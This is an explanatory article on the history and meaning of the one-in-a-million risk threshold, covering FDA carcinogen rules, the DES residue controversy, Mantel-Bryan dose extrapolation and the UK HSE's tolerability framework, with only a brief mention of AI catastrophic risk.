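# The one-in-a-million risk threshold: its origins in regulation and its use for catastrophic AI risk

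## What a one-in-a-million risk figure states

Regulators use numerical risk thresholds to decide which hazards to control and how strictly. One of the best known is one in a million (10⁻⁶). Regulators in several countries require little or no further action once a hazard adds less than this to a person's chance of harm. The figure now also appears in debates over limits for catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence.

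People often quote the standard as "one in a million per year", which merges two different rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the figure to a lifetime. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987) allows residues of a cancer-causing animal drug in meat, milk or eggs only below the concentration that corresponds to a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, applies the figure to the risk of death in a single year. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a yearly risk of death of one in a million is the level below which the agency does not usually ask for further precautions. Over a 70-year life, the British figure adds up to about seventy times the American one.

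### Five things to specify

*Understanding uncertainty* (Spiegelhalter and Pearson, 2010) illustrates a one-in-a-million probability with the chance that twenty tossed coins all land heads, which is 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. To state a risk, a regulator also has to specify the harm, the period covered, the person exposed, how the risk relates to other risks, and what kind of estimate the number is.

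The harm in the FDA's rule is cancer, fatal or not. HSE normally counts deaths. But in 1992, when it published a revised edition of *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), it was advising against large housing developments near chemical plants if a resident's yearly chance of receiving a "dangerous dose" exceeded one in a million. Some people survive a dangerous dose, so this rule was stricter than a one-in-a-million limit on the yearly chance of death.

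A one-in-a-million risk can also be stated for periods other than a year or a lifetime, such as a day. Spiegelhalter and Pearson describe the micromort, a unit that Ronald Howard suggested in the 1970s for a one-in-a-million chance of death, and point out that it means little without a unit of exposure. In 2008, accidents, murder, suicide and other external causes killed about 18,000 of the 54 million people in England and Wales, or roughly one micromort per person per day. One in a million is therefore roughly the average risk of dying from such causes in a day, while HSE uses it as a threshold for a year and the FDA for a lifetime of eating.

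A risk figure can change by a factor of thousands depending on whose risk it measures. HSE called it meaningless to give the national average risk of dying while hang-gliding, one in twenty million, because almost nobody hang-glides. It put the risk for those who do at 1 in 670 a year. HSE therefore calculates risks for a "hypothetical person" with a fixed relation to the hazard. For a nuclear site, its examples are a child who never leaves the nearest house, someone who eats the greatest plausible quantity of the most affected local food, and someone who stays at the point of highest dose throughout a release. The FDA's scientists find the dose that gives a laboratory animal a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, and the agency assumes that the same concentration in the human diet does not significantly increase the risk to people.

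An average can also hide a higher risk to the people a rule should protect. In the later 1990s, the average yearly risk of death from domestic gas in Great Britain was 1 in 1,510,000, below HSE's threshold. Tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks faced a higher risk, and HSE took enforcement action despite the average.

Both agencies mean a risk added to those a person already faces. HSE put the background risk of death at about one in a hundred per year, averaged over a lifetime, so its threshold adds one ten-thousandth of that risk. HSE also estimated in 1992 that one in four Britons would die of cancer. Among a million Britons, about 250,000 would die of cancer anyway, and exposure at the FDA's level would add one case. No study of disease rates could detect that one case, so scientists have to use a model to calculate risks this small.

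A risk calculation can yield a best estimate, which aims at the true value, or an upper-bound estimate, which the analyst deliberately sets high so that the true risk is probably lower. The FDA leans towards caution, using the lowest concentration when separate animal tests give different answers. HSE also tells its assessors to choose cautious figures, but these do not make up for something missing from the calculation. In 1988 HSE put the yearly chance of an uncontrolled release from a modern reactor at about one in a million. Allowing for what it could not then quantify, it estimated the chance at between one in a million and one in 100,000. HSE warned readers not to take such a number literally, but to read it as meaning that the event was roughly a hundred times less likely than their own death in a road accident that year.

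### Converting between a lifetime and a year

If a person faces the same risk *p* in each of *n* years, the chance that the harm happens at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For very small *p*, this is almost exactly *n* × *p*. These calculations usually assume a lifetime of 70 years, so an annual risk is multiplied by 70 to get a lifetime risk, and a lifetime risk is divided by 70 to get an annual one. A lifetime risk of one in a million is therefore about 1.4 in 100 million per year, while an annual risk of one in a million is about 7 in 100,000 per lifetime, or 1 in 14,000.

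The table compares both thresholds with some everyday risks, all in chances per million. The traffic and lightning figures are calculated from HSE's rounded 1992 figures for yearly risk, and the figure for external causes is calculated from Spiegelhalter and Pearson's totals.

| Source of risk | Harm | Per year (in a million) | Over 70 years (in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All external causes, England and Wales | Death | 333 | about 23,000 |
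| Road traffic, Britain | Death | 100 | about 7,000 |
| HSE's threshold | Death | 1 | 70 |
| Lightning, Britain | Death | 0.1 | 7 |
| FDA's threshold | Cancer | 0.014 | 1 |

The risk from lightning is well above the FDA's threshold and well below HSE's. If all 54 million people in England and Wales faced a risk at HSE's threshold, about 54 would die from it each year. At the FDA's threshold, there would be about 54 extra cancers over seventy years, or fewer than one a year.

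Even in the same unit, the two figures are not equivalent, because some people survive cancer and those who die of it mostly die late in life. HSE estimated that a death from radiation-induced cancer shortens life by about 15 years, and an accidental death by about 35. If every cancer at the FDA's threshold is fatal and every death at HSE's is a sudden accident, the expected loss of life over 70 years is about 8 minutes per person at the FDA's threshold and about 21 hours at HSE's. The ratio is roughly 160, compared with 70 before accounting for the years lost per death.

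Dividing by 70 also spreads the risk evenly over a life, which is reasonable for lightning but not for a slow carcinogen. For workers exposed to low doses of radiation, HSE described the risk as close to zero for the first 10 to 20 years and highest 10 to 20 years after exposure stops. The yearly average may therefore match the actual risk in very few years of a worker's life. Spiegelhalter and Pearson compare a sudden risk to a lottery ticket that the survivor throws away at the end of the day. A smoker keeps every ticket, and all of them count in each later draw. They find none of the proposed common scales for immediate and delayed risks entirely satisfactory.

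Analysts also reach the two figures by different methods. If the FDA's figure overstates the true risk by more than HSE's does, the real gap is even wider. The factor of seventy accurately reflects the difference between the two periods, but it is only a rough guide to how much harm each rule permits.

### One person's risk and society's risk

Everything so far concerns individual risk, the chance that a given source harms one specified or typical person over a stated period. Societal risk is the chance that a single event harms many people. Analysts state it as a set of frequencies for events that cause different numbers of deaths.

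Suppose each of the 1,000 people in a village owns a heater that has a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing only its owner. A chlorine tank near the village has a one-in-a-million chance per year of bursting and killing everyone. Each villager's individual risk is the same from the heater as from the tank, and both hazards cause an average of one death per thousand years. But the heaters kill people one at a time, about a thousand years apart, while the tank will probably not burst for many thousands of years but would kill all 1,000 people at once if it did. Only a measure of societal risk, such as an F-N curve (a graph of how often events kill N or more people), distinguishes the two hazards. A villager's individual risk from the tank would also be the same if the tank threatened fifty people or fifty million.

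Individual risk and societal risk are easy to treat as interchangeable. The Open University's *Communicating risk* suggests using comparisons to help people who struggle with small probabilities, and likens the risk of a British nuclear power station releasing radiation that kills 100 people to the risk of dying on a ten-mile cycle ride. Even if the probabilities match, the radiation release would kill 100 times as many people. HSE has at times used individual risk as a stand-in for societal risk, and explained in 1992 that it did so because societal risk was too difficult to calculate.

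### De minimis, tolerable, broadly acceptable

A *de minimis* risk is one that the law or a decision-maker treats as too small to consider. The term comes from a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. HSE divides risks into three levels. It defined a *tolerable* risk as one that people live with for the sake of some benefit, on the understanding that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. HSE regards risks above this level as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, whatever the benefits. Risks below it are *broadly acceptable*, and HSE does not normally ask for them to be reduced further.

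British law requires employers to make risks in the tolerable region "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The legal test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. An employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. An employer may therefore have to pay for a measure that costs more than its benefits are worth. In HSE's examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly is not.

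For chemical sites, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (COMAH is the British regime for major accident hazards) sets out what an operator must do in each of the three risk regions. If the risk is intolerable, the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost. If it is tolerable, the operator must show that the risk at that particular site is ALARP. If it is broadly acceptable, following current codes and good practice may be enough.

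"Broadly acceptable" is close to de minimis but not quite the same, and HSE has not always distinguished the two. In 1992 it described the boundary as the point where a risk becomes "truly negligible" beside the other risks of life. Later in the same document it put the boundary at one in a million per year and called that risk "not altogether negligible", about the same as the chance of electrocution at home. The 2001 guidance is consistent with the stricter description, since employers must still take any reasonably practicable precaution even when the risk is this low.

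### Screening level, target and limit

Two regulators can agree on the harm, the period and the person and still disagree about what should happen when a risk exceeds the threshold. A threshold can be a screening level, below which nobody investigates further; a target, which operators work towards but may miss for a time; or a limit, which they must never exceed.

HSE's advice on new housing near chemical plants used one in a million as a screening level. As HSE described the practice in 2001, it raised no safety objection to most housing where the yearly risk of death was below that level. Between one and ten in a million, it considered factors such as the number of residents and their vulnerability, and above ten in a million it advised against any significant development. The "benchmark" in the 1992 nuclear guidance, 1 in 100,000 per year for members of the public near new power stations,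 was a target. HSE expected new designs to meet it but did not automatically require old ones to do so. The limit for the public near any large industrial plant remained 1 in 10,000 per year. HSE wrote that an employer must meet basic standards of this kind even if doing so puts it out of business.

For the public, HSE thus leaves a hundredfold gap between the level below which it stops asking for further risk reduction and the level above which it forbids the activity, and ALARP applies within that gap. The FDA's rule has no middle range. Below one in a million, the agency treats the residue as no significant risk, and above it the company cannot get approval unless the agency grants a waiver. *It's a question of balance* (Ochert, 2000) describes a bill before Congress around 1990 that went further and would have immediately closed any factory adding a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer.

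A factory that gives its most exposed neighbour a lifetime cancer risk of three in a million would have had to shut under that bill. If one in a million were a target instead, the owner would have to plan improvements, and if it were a screening level, an official would open a file. Averaged over a lifetime, the factory's risk is more than twenty times below HSE's yearly threshold, so it would not attract attention.

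## From a ban on carcinogens to a "virtually safe" dose, 1958 to 1973

The FDA adopted its one-in-a-million rule to administer a law that, on its face, allowed no added cancer risk. In 1958 Congress passed the Food Additives Amendment, which required manufacturers to show that a new food ingredient was safe before selling it. On the House floor, members added a sentence now known as the Delaney Clause, after James Delaney, the New York congressman whose hearings on chemicals in food had led to the bill. The clause bars the FDA from treating as safe any additive found "to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal".

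Merrill, the FDA's former chief counsel, explains in *Regulating Carcinogens in Food* (1978) that the agency's scientists could decide whether an experiment was appropriate and whether benign tumours counted as cancer. But once they concluded that an additive caused cancer in animals, they had to refuse it, however small the dose or useful the product. Officials at first objected that the clause was redundant, since the bill's general safety test already covered cancer, but dropped their objection to reassure people who wanted the disease named. By Merrill's count, the FDA banned 14 food constituents as carcinogens between the early 1950s and 1977, and expressly invoked the clause for only three.

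### Safety factors and thresholds

The FDA already had a way to set safe doses of other poisons. Between 1949 and 1955, two of its toxicologists, Arnold Lehman and O. Garth Fitzhugh, published a method that divides a dose with no visible effect on test animals by a safety factor, usually 100. The method assumes a threshold, a dose below which the chemical does no harm. Until about 1960, regulators assessed cancer risks in much the same way as other risks, according to *Cancer Risk Assessment and the Biostatistical Revolution of the 1970s* (Crump, 2018).

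Scientists who studied how radiation and chemicals cause cancer had different ideas from traditional toxicologists about thresholds and about whether the damage could be reversed. Rodricks (2019) calls the difference radical in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, a memoir of his years as an FDA scientist. The biological argument against a threshold is that a mutation in a single cell can lead to a tumour. If so, even a tiny dose of a chemical that causes such mutations carries some risk, and the risk may rise in proportion to the dose. Crump dates general recognition of this to the 1970s, well after Congress passed the Delaney Clause.

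In 1960, Arthur Flemming, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department included the FDA, defended the clause on more modest grounds. He told a House committee that he had no basis for requesting the power to set safe doses of carcinogens, because nobody knew how to set one. That argument left open the possibility that safe doses existed and that somebody might learn to estimate them.

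Flemming had recently had to act without such a method. Shortly before Thanksgiving 1959, inspectors found traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller in cranberries, and he advised Americans not to buy any that year. The scare nearly ruined the industry. According to *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991), the department then asked the National Cancer Institute to help decide which carcinogens were safe and at what levels. Its director asked Nathan Mantel, a statistician there, how many animals a safety test required. Mantel and his colleague W. Ray Bryan published their answer in 1961.

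### Meat with "no residue"

Congress loosened the ban before any regulator used that answer. It did so because of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that makes cattle and sheep gain more weight on less feed. The FDA had approved DES for cattle feed in 1954 and as an ear implant in 1955. DES causes cancer in animals, so the Delaney Clause would ordinarily have kept new DES products off the market. But treated animals seemed to clear the drug quickly, and in 1962 Congress created an exception, the DES proviso. A farmer could give livestock a carcinogenic drug if it did not harm the animals and if a government-approved test found "no residue" in their meat, milk or eggs.

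Members of Congress had been warned about this problem. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reviewed their debates in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995). Flemming's successor, Abraham Ribicoff, assured the House that the principle of allowing no carcinogens in food would remain "unimpaired". Representative Leonor Sullivan doubted it, because new tests kept revealing residues that older ones had missed. She recalled that the government had spent $10 million removing hormone-treated chickens from sale after residues turned up in their skin. The House rejected her amendment to delete the proviso. Manufacturers worried instead that officials would keep adopting more sensitive tests and cancelling old approvals. Flemming had promised in 1960 not to do so without a clear scientific need. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that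 the proviso could not have left the original principle intact, because a drug could pass the approved test and still leave a residue too small for that test to detect.

The FDA approved two tests for DES in 1963. One used the response of a mouse's uterus to measure total oestrogen activity, down to 2 parts per billion. The other, paper chromatography, was supposed to distinguish DES from natural oestrogens at levels above 10 parts per billion. For nearly a decade, meat from properly treated animals passed these tests. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture tried a more sensitive technique, gas-liquid chromatography, and detected small amounts of DES in beef livers. Its scientists also gave cattle radioactively labelled DES and found residues 120 days after implantation, at levels too low for the approved tests to detect. Meanwhile, researchers had identified DES as the probable cause of a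 vaginal cancer in some daughters of women who had taken it during pregnancy.

The FDA withdrew its approval of DES in feed in August 1972 and of the implants in April 1973, while stating that it had no evidence of a public health hazard. A federal appeals court overturned the withdrawal for the implants in January 1974, mainly because the FDA had denied the manufacturers a hearing (*Hess & Clark, Division of Rhodia, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1974). The court also held that the FDA could not rely on the Delaney Clause, because the agency had not approved the tests that found the residues, so a liver in which government scientists had measured DES could still legally contain "no residue".

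A residue too small for the approved tests to detect could still contain trillions of molecules. In *Diethylstilbestrol; Withdrawal of Approval of New Animal Drug Applications; Commissioner's Decision* (1979), the FDA commissioner noted that 100 grams of liver containing 2 parts per billion of DES held about 450 trillion molecules of it. Morris Cranmer, director of the National Center for Toxicological Research, pointed out in *Reflections in Toxicology* (1974) that to prove a sample contained no residue, a chemist would have to analyse all of it with a method that could detect a single molecule.

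Rodricks objected that the detection limit had become the safety standard, although it reflected chemists' skill rather than the danger to consumers. If a potent carcinogen was harder to detect than a weak one, the FDA might permit more of it. He had seen a similar problem with aflatoxin, a mould poison found in peanuts, which the proviso did not cover. The FDA lowered its aflatoxin limit by a third as tests improved, and by 1972 chemists could detect a tenth of the new limit. If the agency had kept lowering the limit to match, farmers would have lost a large share of the peanut crop. Mantel, Bohidar and colleagues (1975), in *An improved Mantel-Bryan procedure for 'safety' testing of carcinogens*, wrote that a ban on detectable residues protects people too little when tests are crude and becomes far too restrictive when tests are extremely sensitive. They proposed calculating a "safe" dose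 first and requiring only that a test could detect anything above it.

### Calculating a virtually safe dose

Mantel and Bryan (1961) published the original method for this calculation in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*. They started from the fact that no experiment can prove absolute safety. If 1,000 mice take a chemical and none develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 0.46%. It would take about 460 million tumour-free mice to show directly, with 99% confidence, that the risk was below 1 in 100 million. In a group that large, a few animals would fall ill with unusual conditions anyway, and nobody could rule out the chemical as the cause. Mantel and Bryan also warned that demanding absolute safety could lead officials to accept a tumour-free result in 100 animals as proof of it.

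Their alternative was to test a manageable number of animals at a fairly high dose and calculate the effects of much lower doses. The calculation has three steps, shown here for an experiment in which none of 100 animals develops a tumour.

1. **Choose a permitted risk.** Mantel and Bryan used 1 in 100 million and called it "virtual safety".

2. **Find the highest plausible risk at the tested dose.** This is the risk *P* at which a result as good as the one observed would occur only 1% of the time. For no tumours in 100 animals, (1 − *P*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.01, so *P* is about 4.5%. If 10 of the 100 animals had developed tumours, the upper limit would be about 19%.

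3. **Reduce the dose until the calculated risk falls to the permitted level.** Mantel and Bryan assumed that each tenfold cut in dose lowers the response by one probit.

A probit is a unit for measuring percentages by their position on the normal, or bell-shaped, curve, and equals one standard deviation. A response of 50% lies at the centre of the curve, 16% lies one probit below it, and 2.3% lies two below. Under the one-probit rule, each tenfold cut in dose lowers the response by one probit. If a dose gives tumours to half the animals, a tenth of that dose would give tumours to 16%, a hundredth to 2.3%, a thousandth to 0.13% and a ten-thousandth to 0.003%. The risk falls by a larger factor with each cut, from about three for the first to more than forty for the fourth.

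In the worked example, the upper limit of 4.5% lies 1.695 standard deviations below the centre, and a risk of 1 in 100 million lies 5.612 below. The difference is 3.917 probits, so the dose must fall by a factor of 10^3.917, or about 8,300. A risk of 1 in a million lies 4.753 standard deviations below the centre, so the dose must fall by a factor of 10^3.058, or about 1,140.

The table gives the virtually safe dose as a fraction of the tested dose for experiments of several sizes. The last column uses the straight-line method, which divides the permitted risk by the upper limit. The probit figures for a risk of 1 in 100 million come from Mantel and Bryan, and those for one in a million come from Cranmer.

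| Animals tested, none with tumours | Upper limit on risk | Probit rule, 1 in 100 million | Probit rule, 1 in a million | Straight line, 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.8% | 1/18,000 | 1/2,500 | 1/88,000 |
| 100 | 4.5% | 1/8,300 | 1/1,140 | 1/45,000 |
| 500 | 0.92% | 1/1,800 | 1/250 | 1/9,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.46% | 1/1,000 | 1/140 | 1/4,600 |

A larger experiment that finds no tumours gives a higher permitted dose, because the upper limit on the tumour rate is lower. Under the older approach, a small experiment could help a manufacturer because it was less likely to reveal tumours. Mantel and Bryan reversed that incentive, and they saw no need for the government to prescribe a minimum number of animals.

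Mantel and Bryan tried the procedure on methylcholanthrene, a powerful carcinogen. Bryan and a colleague had reported in 1943 on mice given a single injection at one of twelve doses, from 0.000244 to 1 milligram. No tumours appeared at the four lowest doses, 3 of 17 mice developed them at 0.0078 milligrams, and every mouse did at the four highest doses. Mantel and Bryan calculated a safe dose from the results at each level and kept the highest. They assumed that mice without tumours at one dose would also have had none at lower doses, and added them to the counts for those doses. The highest safe dose came from the second-lowest level, which had 79 tumour-free mice after this pooling and an upper limit of 5.7% on the tumour rate. This virtually safe dose was 9 × 10⁻⁸ milligrams per mouse, more than 80,000 times below the lowest dose that had produced a tumour. They conceded that such a low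 figure would rule out any practical use in food, but thought a virtually zero tolerance appropriate for such a potent carcinogen.

### The choice of curve

The procedure is cautious only if the true response falls by an average of at least one probit per tenfold cut in dose. Mantel and Bryan thought this a safe assumption because ordinary poisons showed slopes of 10 to 50 probits, antibiotics about 3 and virus experiments about 2. They chose a lower slope than any of these because laboratory mice are inbred and respond alike, while a mixed human population probably responds over a wider range of doses. The fitted slope in the methylcholanthrene experiment was about 2.6, and using it from the same starting point would have made the safe dose roughly 300 times higher.

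But some slopes are below one. Cranmer put the slope for lung cancer in smokers at about 0.75, and wrote that the notable exceptions in animal experiments were the hormones used to promote growth in livestock. DES is one of them, so the assumption was least secure for the drug that had prompted the proviso. At a slope of 0.75, the one-in-a-million dose in the worked example drops from 1/1,140 to about 1/12,000 of the tested dose.

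A steeper slope gives a higher dose for the same risk. With a slope of two, the dose for a risk of 1 in 100 million is 1/91 of the tested dose, according to Cranmer, which is close to the traditional safety factor of 100. A toxicologist who divided by 100 after a clean test on 100 animals was therefore also extrapolating, but without stating the slope or the risk. If the slope were one, the same division would leave an upper-limit risk of about 1 in 9,000. Cranmer also reproduced estimates for benzo(a)pyrene, a carcinogen in charcoal-broiled meat. At one level of intake, the calculated risk was one in a million with a slope of one and 1 in 100 trillion with a slope of 1.5.

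A different curve can change the answer even more than a different slope. The simplest alternative, which Mantel helped to describe in 1970, is a straight line from the upper limit at the tested dose to zero risk at zero dose. Risk is then proportional to dose, so reducing the risk from 4.5% to one in a million means cutting the dose by a factor of 45,000.

The choice of extrapolation rule can change the allowed dose more than the choice of permitted risk. Under the probit rule, raising the permitted risk a hundredfold, from 1 in 100 million to one in a million, increases the allowed dose about sevenfold. Replacing the probit rule with a straight line, with the permitted risk held at one in a million, cuts the allowed dose about fortyfold. A regulator who made both changes would raise the stated risk limit a hundredfold but cut the allowed dose to about a fifth of its original level.

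Animal experiments cannot show which curve is right. Cranmer compared three curves that all predict tumours in 50% of animals at one dose and in 16% at a quarter of that dose. Between tumour rates of 8% and 92%, the range that experiments usually cover, the curves are nearly impossible to tell apart. Even at rates of 2% to 4%, distinguishing two of them would take several thousand animals, and the curve that fitted better might still be wrong at lower doses. Yet at a risk of one in a million, the dose from the probit curve is about a thousand times the dose from the "one-hit" curve. The one-hit model comes from radiation research and assumes that a single event, such as one particle striking a cell, can be enough to cause the effect. Its curve is almost a straight line at low doses. Mantel and Bryan knew of this model and noted that it would be more cautious than their own rule at low doses.

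If cancer risk is proportional to dose, the probit rule fails at the low doses it was designed for. A tenfold cut in dose that takes the risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million lowers the response by only about half a probit. Suppose the true risk in the worked example is 4.5% at the tested dose and falls in a straight line. The dose that the probit rule assigns to a risk of 1 in 100 million would then carry a risk of about 5 in a million, some 500 times higher. Rodricks recalls that by the time the FDA settled on a final rule, several publications had shown that a straight line gave a reliable upper-bound estimate at low doses and the probit method did not.

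### "Out of a hat"

Mantel and Bryan called their permitted risk, 99% confidence level and slope arbitrary, and wrote that other definitions of virtual safety "may be employed as conditions require". When later asked how he had arrived at 1 in 100 million, Mantel answered, "We just pulled it out of a hat." The only source for this remark is Kelly, who collected it while asking officials where one in a million came from, but it agrees with what Mantel and Bryan had published.

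A risk level of 1 in 100 million was arbitrary, but it could still be sensible. About one American in six was dying of cancer at the time, and Cranmer calculated that this added risk would mean about two more cancer deaths among everyone then living in the United States. He described the figure as an illustration and chose it because it probably would not conflict with the intent of the Delaney Clause. He thought scientists could estimate the dose for a given risk, but the public had to decide through open discussion how much risk to accept, weighing the benefits of each chemical. Mantel and Bryan had left that decision to whoever used their method. In 1973 the FDA proposed using the method with a risk level of 1 in 100 million to define "no residue".

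## The FDA adopts one in a million, 1973 to today

The DES proviso did not mention an acceptable level of cancer risk, but it let the FDA decide which tests inspectors use to look for residues, and the agency used that power to set its risk limit. A company that wanted to sell a carcinogenic animal drug would have to supply a test sensitive enough to find any residue above the dose that matched the chosen risk. FDA officials called this the "sensitivity of the method" approach. Merrill pointed out that it also, in effect, set the permitted amount of residue, because any residue that the approved test could not find legally counted as no residue.

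Until 1977 the agency had no formal criteria for these tests. It reviewed each drug separately and generally asked that the best available method detect nothing. In 1972 Klemens Johnson, of the FDA's Bureau of Veterinary Medicine, wrote a memorandum criticising its methods and listed 19 possibly carcinogenic drugs for which no adequate test existed. Merrill reports that the Bureau's director tried to recall and suppress every copy, which led to a congressional investigation.

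### From 1 in 100 million to one in a million

In the July 1973 proposal, the FDA called the dose at Mantel and Bryan's risk level of 1 in 100 million "an arbitrary but conservative level of maximum exposure". The quotation comes from *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, an unsigned set of research notes that quotes the FDA's three notices from those years. The limit applied to a consumer's risk after an allowance for intermittent exposure. In the FDA's example, the allowance was a factor of 0.10, so a calculated risk of 1 in 10 million would meet the limit.

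In February 1977 the FDA issued a final rule that kept Mantel and Bryan's calculation but raised the permitted risk a hundredfold, to one in a million. The commissioner considered this level "of insignificant public health concern" and noted for comparison that the average risk of dying in a motor vehicle accident was about 1 in 4,000 per year. But the FDA's figure covers a lifetime. Over 70 years the road risk is about 1 in 57, which is 17,500 times the FDA's level. Comparing the two published numbers directly gives a ratio of only 250, which makes the commissioner's case look weaker than it was.

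The 1977 rule also required companies to switch to a more sensitive test whenever a practicable one appeared, even if the old test met the FDA's standard. Merrill thought this undercut one of the rule's purposes, freeing manufacturers from constant pressure to look for ever smaller residues. The FDA rejected a stricter reading of the law, under which only drugs proven to leave no residue could qualify. That reading would have made the exception a "Catch-22" that no drug could satisfy, because modern chemistry had shown that every drug leaves some residue.

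### Peter Barton Hutt's proposal

Rodricks credits the one-in-a-million figure to Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's general counsel. In the late summer of 1974, Rodricks took a three-page memo to Leo Friedman, the agency's head of toxicology, objecting to the use of detection limits as safety standards. Friedman had been thinking along similar lines and gave him half a dozen papers to read, including Mantel and Bryan's. Rodricks arranged for Mantel to give a seminar at the FDA, then worked for several months with two agency statisticians to apply Mantel and Bryan's method to aflatoxin.

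That work brought him into a second project, on animal drugs, which Hutt was leading. After long discussions with Rodricks and other scientists, Hutt proposed treating a dose as safe if its lifetime cancer risk was below one in a million. He dropped the word "virtually" from Mantel and Bryan's "virtually safe dose". He used to say that the FDA did not permit doses of added carcinogens that were only virtually safe. Many of the agency's toxicologists were uncomfortable with the approach.

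Hutt was general counsel until 1975, so he probably made the proposal in 1974 or 1975, about two years before the commissioner adopted the figure. Rodricks's account is consistent with the published record on the number but not on the calculation. Writing more than forty years later, he recalls that Hutt's proposal used a straight-line model, but the 1977 rule specified Mantel and Bryan's probit method. Rodricks may have mixed up the 1977 rule with its successor, or Hutt may have preferred a method that the agency did not adopt until later. Rodricks calls the choice of risk level a policy decision and does not explain why Hutt chose one in a million.

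### The 1979 defence of the number

In *Animal Health Institute v. Califano* (1978), a federal district court in Washington set aside the 1977 rule because the FDA had not given manufacturers an adequate chance to comment on the scientific reasoning behind the final criteria. Merrill found nothing in the opinion to suggest that the basic approach was unlawful. In March 1979 the FDA published the criteria again as a proposal, with only a few changes. Among them, it dropped without explanation the requirement to adopt more sensitive tests as they appeared.

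In the 1979 notice, the FDA defended the number much more fully. It observed that traditional safety factors produce a "safe" dose without anyone having to consider how much risk remains. For carcinogens, the commissioner thought the agency had "squarely to face the level of risk". He had concluded that 1 in 100 million limited the use of drugs too much and did little for public health. The FDA said a better number should not significantly increase human cancer risk but should otherwise be as high as possible, so that companies could sell the carcinogenic drugs and additives that Congress had decided to allow.

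The two conditions lead to one in a million only with a further judgement about where a significant risk begins. Suggestions from outside the agency had ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The FDA admitted that it was "difficult to choose between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000" and said it had picked the more cautious figure to protect human health. But the first condition ruled out 1 in 10,000 if that risk was significant, and the second required the FDA to choose it over one in a million if it was not. The agency did not decide which was the case and relied on a general preference for caution.

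By Cranmer's arithmetic, a risk of one in a million would mean about 200 more cancer deaths among everyone then living in the United States, while a risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 20,000.

The FDA expected far lower totals than these, because it had calculated the risk for an extreme case, a person who ate the maximum residue every day for life and whose diet was one-third meat. Merrill reports that the agency believed the most likely risk was several orders of magnitude below one in a million. But the limit applied to each drug separately. If all 19 drugs on Johnson's list had proved carcinogenic, someone who ate residues of each at its limit would have faced a calculated risk of 19 in a million.

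The FDA would not weigh the benefits of individual drugs either. It had already considered the usefulness of such drugs when it chose the limit, which would apply equally to a drug that cured a serious cattle disease and to one that only saved feed.

### Kelly's account and the 1979 notice

Two claims in Kelly's history of the figure conflict with this record: that the FDA received only two comments, and that it denied setting an acceptable risk. According to *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings*, the FDA wrote in 1979 that "many comments" had criticised 1 in 100 million as unnecessarily conservative. Kelly may have been counting a narrower group, such as comments on one particular question, but "two" is wrong as a count of all the comments.

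The second claim is partly right. In 1979 the FDA used the phrase "acceptable risk level" when it set out its two conditions, and Merrill also noted that the agency called the risk acceptable. But in 1977 and 1987 it defended the level as insignificant. An agency that calls a risk acceptable admits that the risk matters and has to explain why people should bear it. Calling the risk insignificant let the FDA avoid that explanation, which was convenient because the law seemed to forbid any added cancer risk from food additives.

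While the 1979 proposal was still open, the FDA ended the use of DES in livestock. In June the commissioner withdrew eleven approvals for DES implants and feed products. On the same day, the FDA revoked the regulation naming the mouse-uterus and paper-chromatography tests as the approved method, which had protected the manufacturers in court in 1974. Without an approved method, DES could no longer qualify for the exception Congress had created for it. Rodricks says the decision rested partly on the failure of DES residues to meet the new risk-based criteria, although the FDA had not yet finalized them.

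### The switch to a straight line

The FDA issued another proposal in October 1985 and a final rule on 31 December 1987. The final rule extrapolated in a straight line, according to *FDA "Sensitivity of the Method" final rule*, a companion set of unsigned notes. The agency uses the tumour data to estimate the dose that would cause tumours in 1% of the test animals. It then extrapolates from the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk at that dose to find the dose that carries a one-in-a-million risk.

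The FDA therefore changed its method between February 1977 and December 1987. The decision inside the agency probably came early in that period. Rodricks, who left the FDA around 1980, remembers assuring scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the FDA had chosen the linear model.

The table applies the three versions to the same result, a tested dose at which the upper limit on the tumour risk is 2%.

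| FDA text | Permitted lifetime risk | Extrapolation | Allowed dose, as a fraction of the tested dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 proposal | 1 in 100 million | Probit rule | 1/3,600 |
| 1977 rule | 1 in a million | Probit rule | 1/500 |
| 1987 rule | 1 in a million | Straight line | 1/20,000 |

The comparison is approximate because Mantel and Bryan used a 99% confidence limit and the 1987 rule used a 95% one. Manufacturers had won a hundredfold increase in the permitted risk, but a change in the calculation then more than cancelled the benefit.

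By 1987 the FDA could also report "a clear consensus" among commenters that risks of about one in a million were insignificant. Commenters agreed less about higher levels, though some thought that 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000 might also be insignificant. One commenter suggested that the actual risk probably lay between one in a million and a much lower level that nobody could determine. The agency acknowledged that the seemingly precise results of a risk assessment depend partly on scientific and policy judgements.

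The FDA also relaxed its second condition. In 1979 it had wanted the permitted risk to be as high as possible without being significant, but by 1987 it required only a level high enough to allow the use of carcinogenic animal drugs and additives. Many levels could meet this weaker condition, and one in a million had the advantage that few people objected to it as too high.

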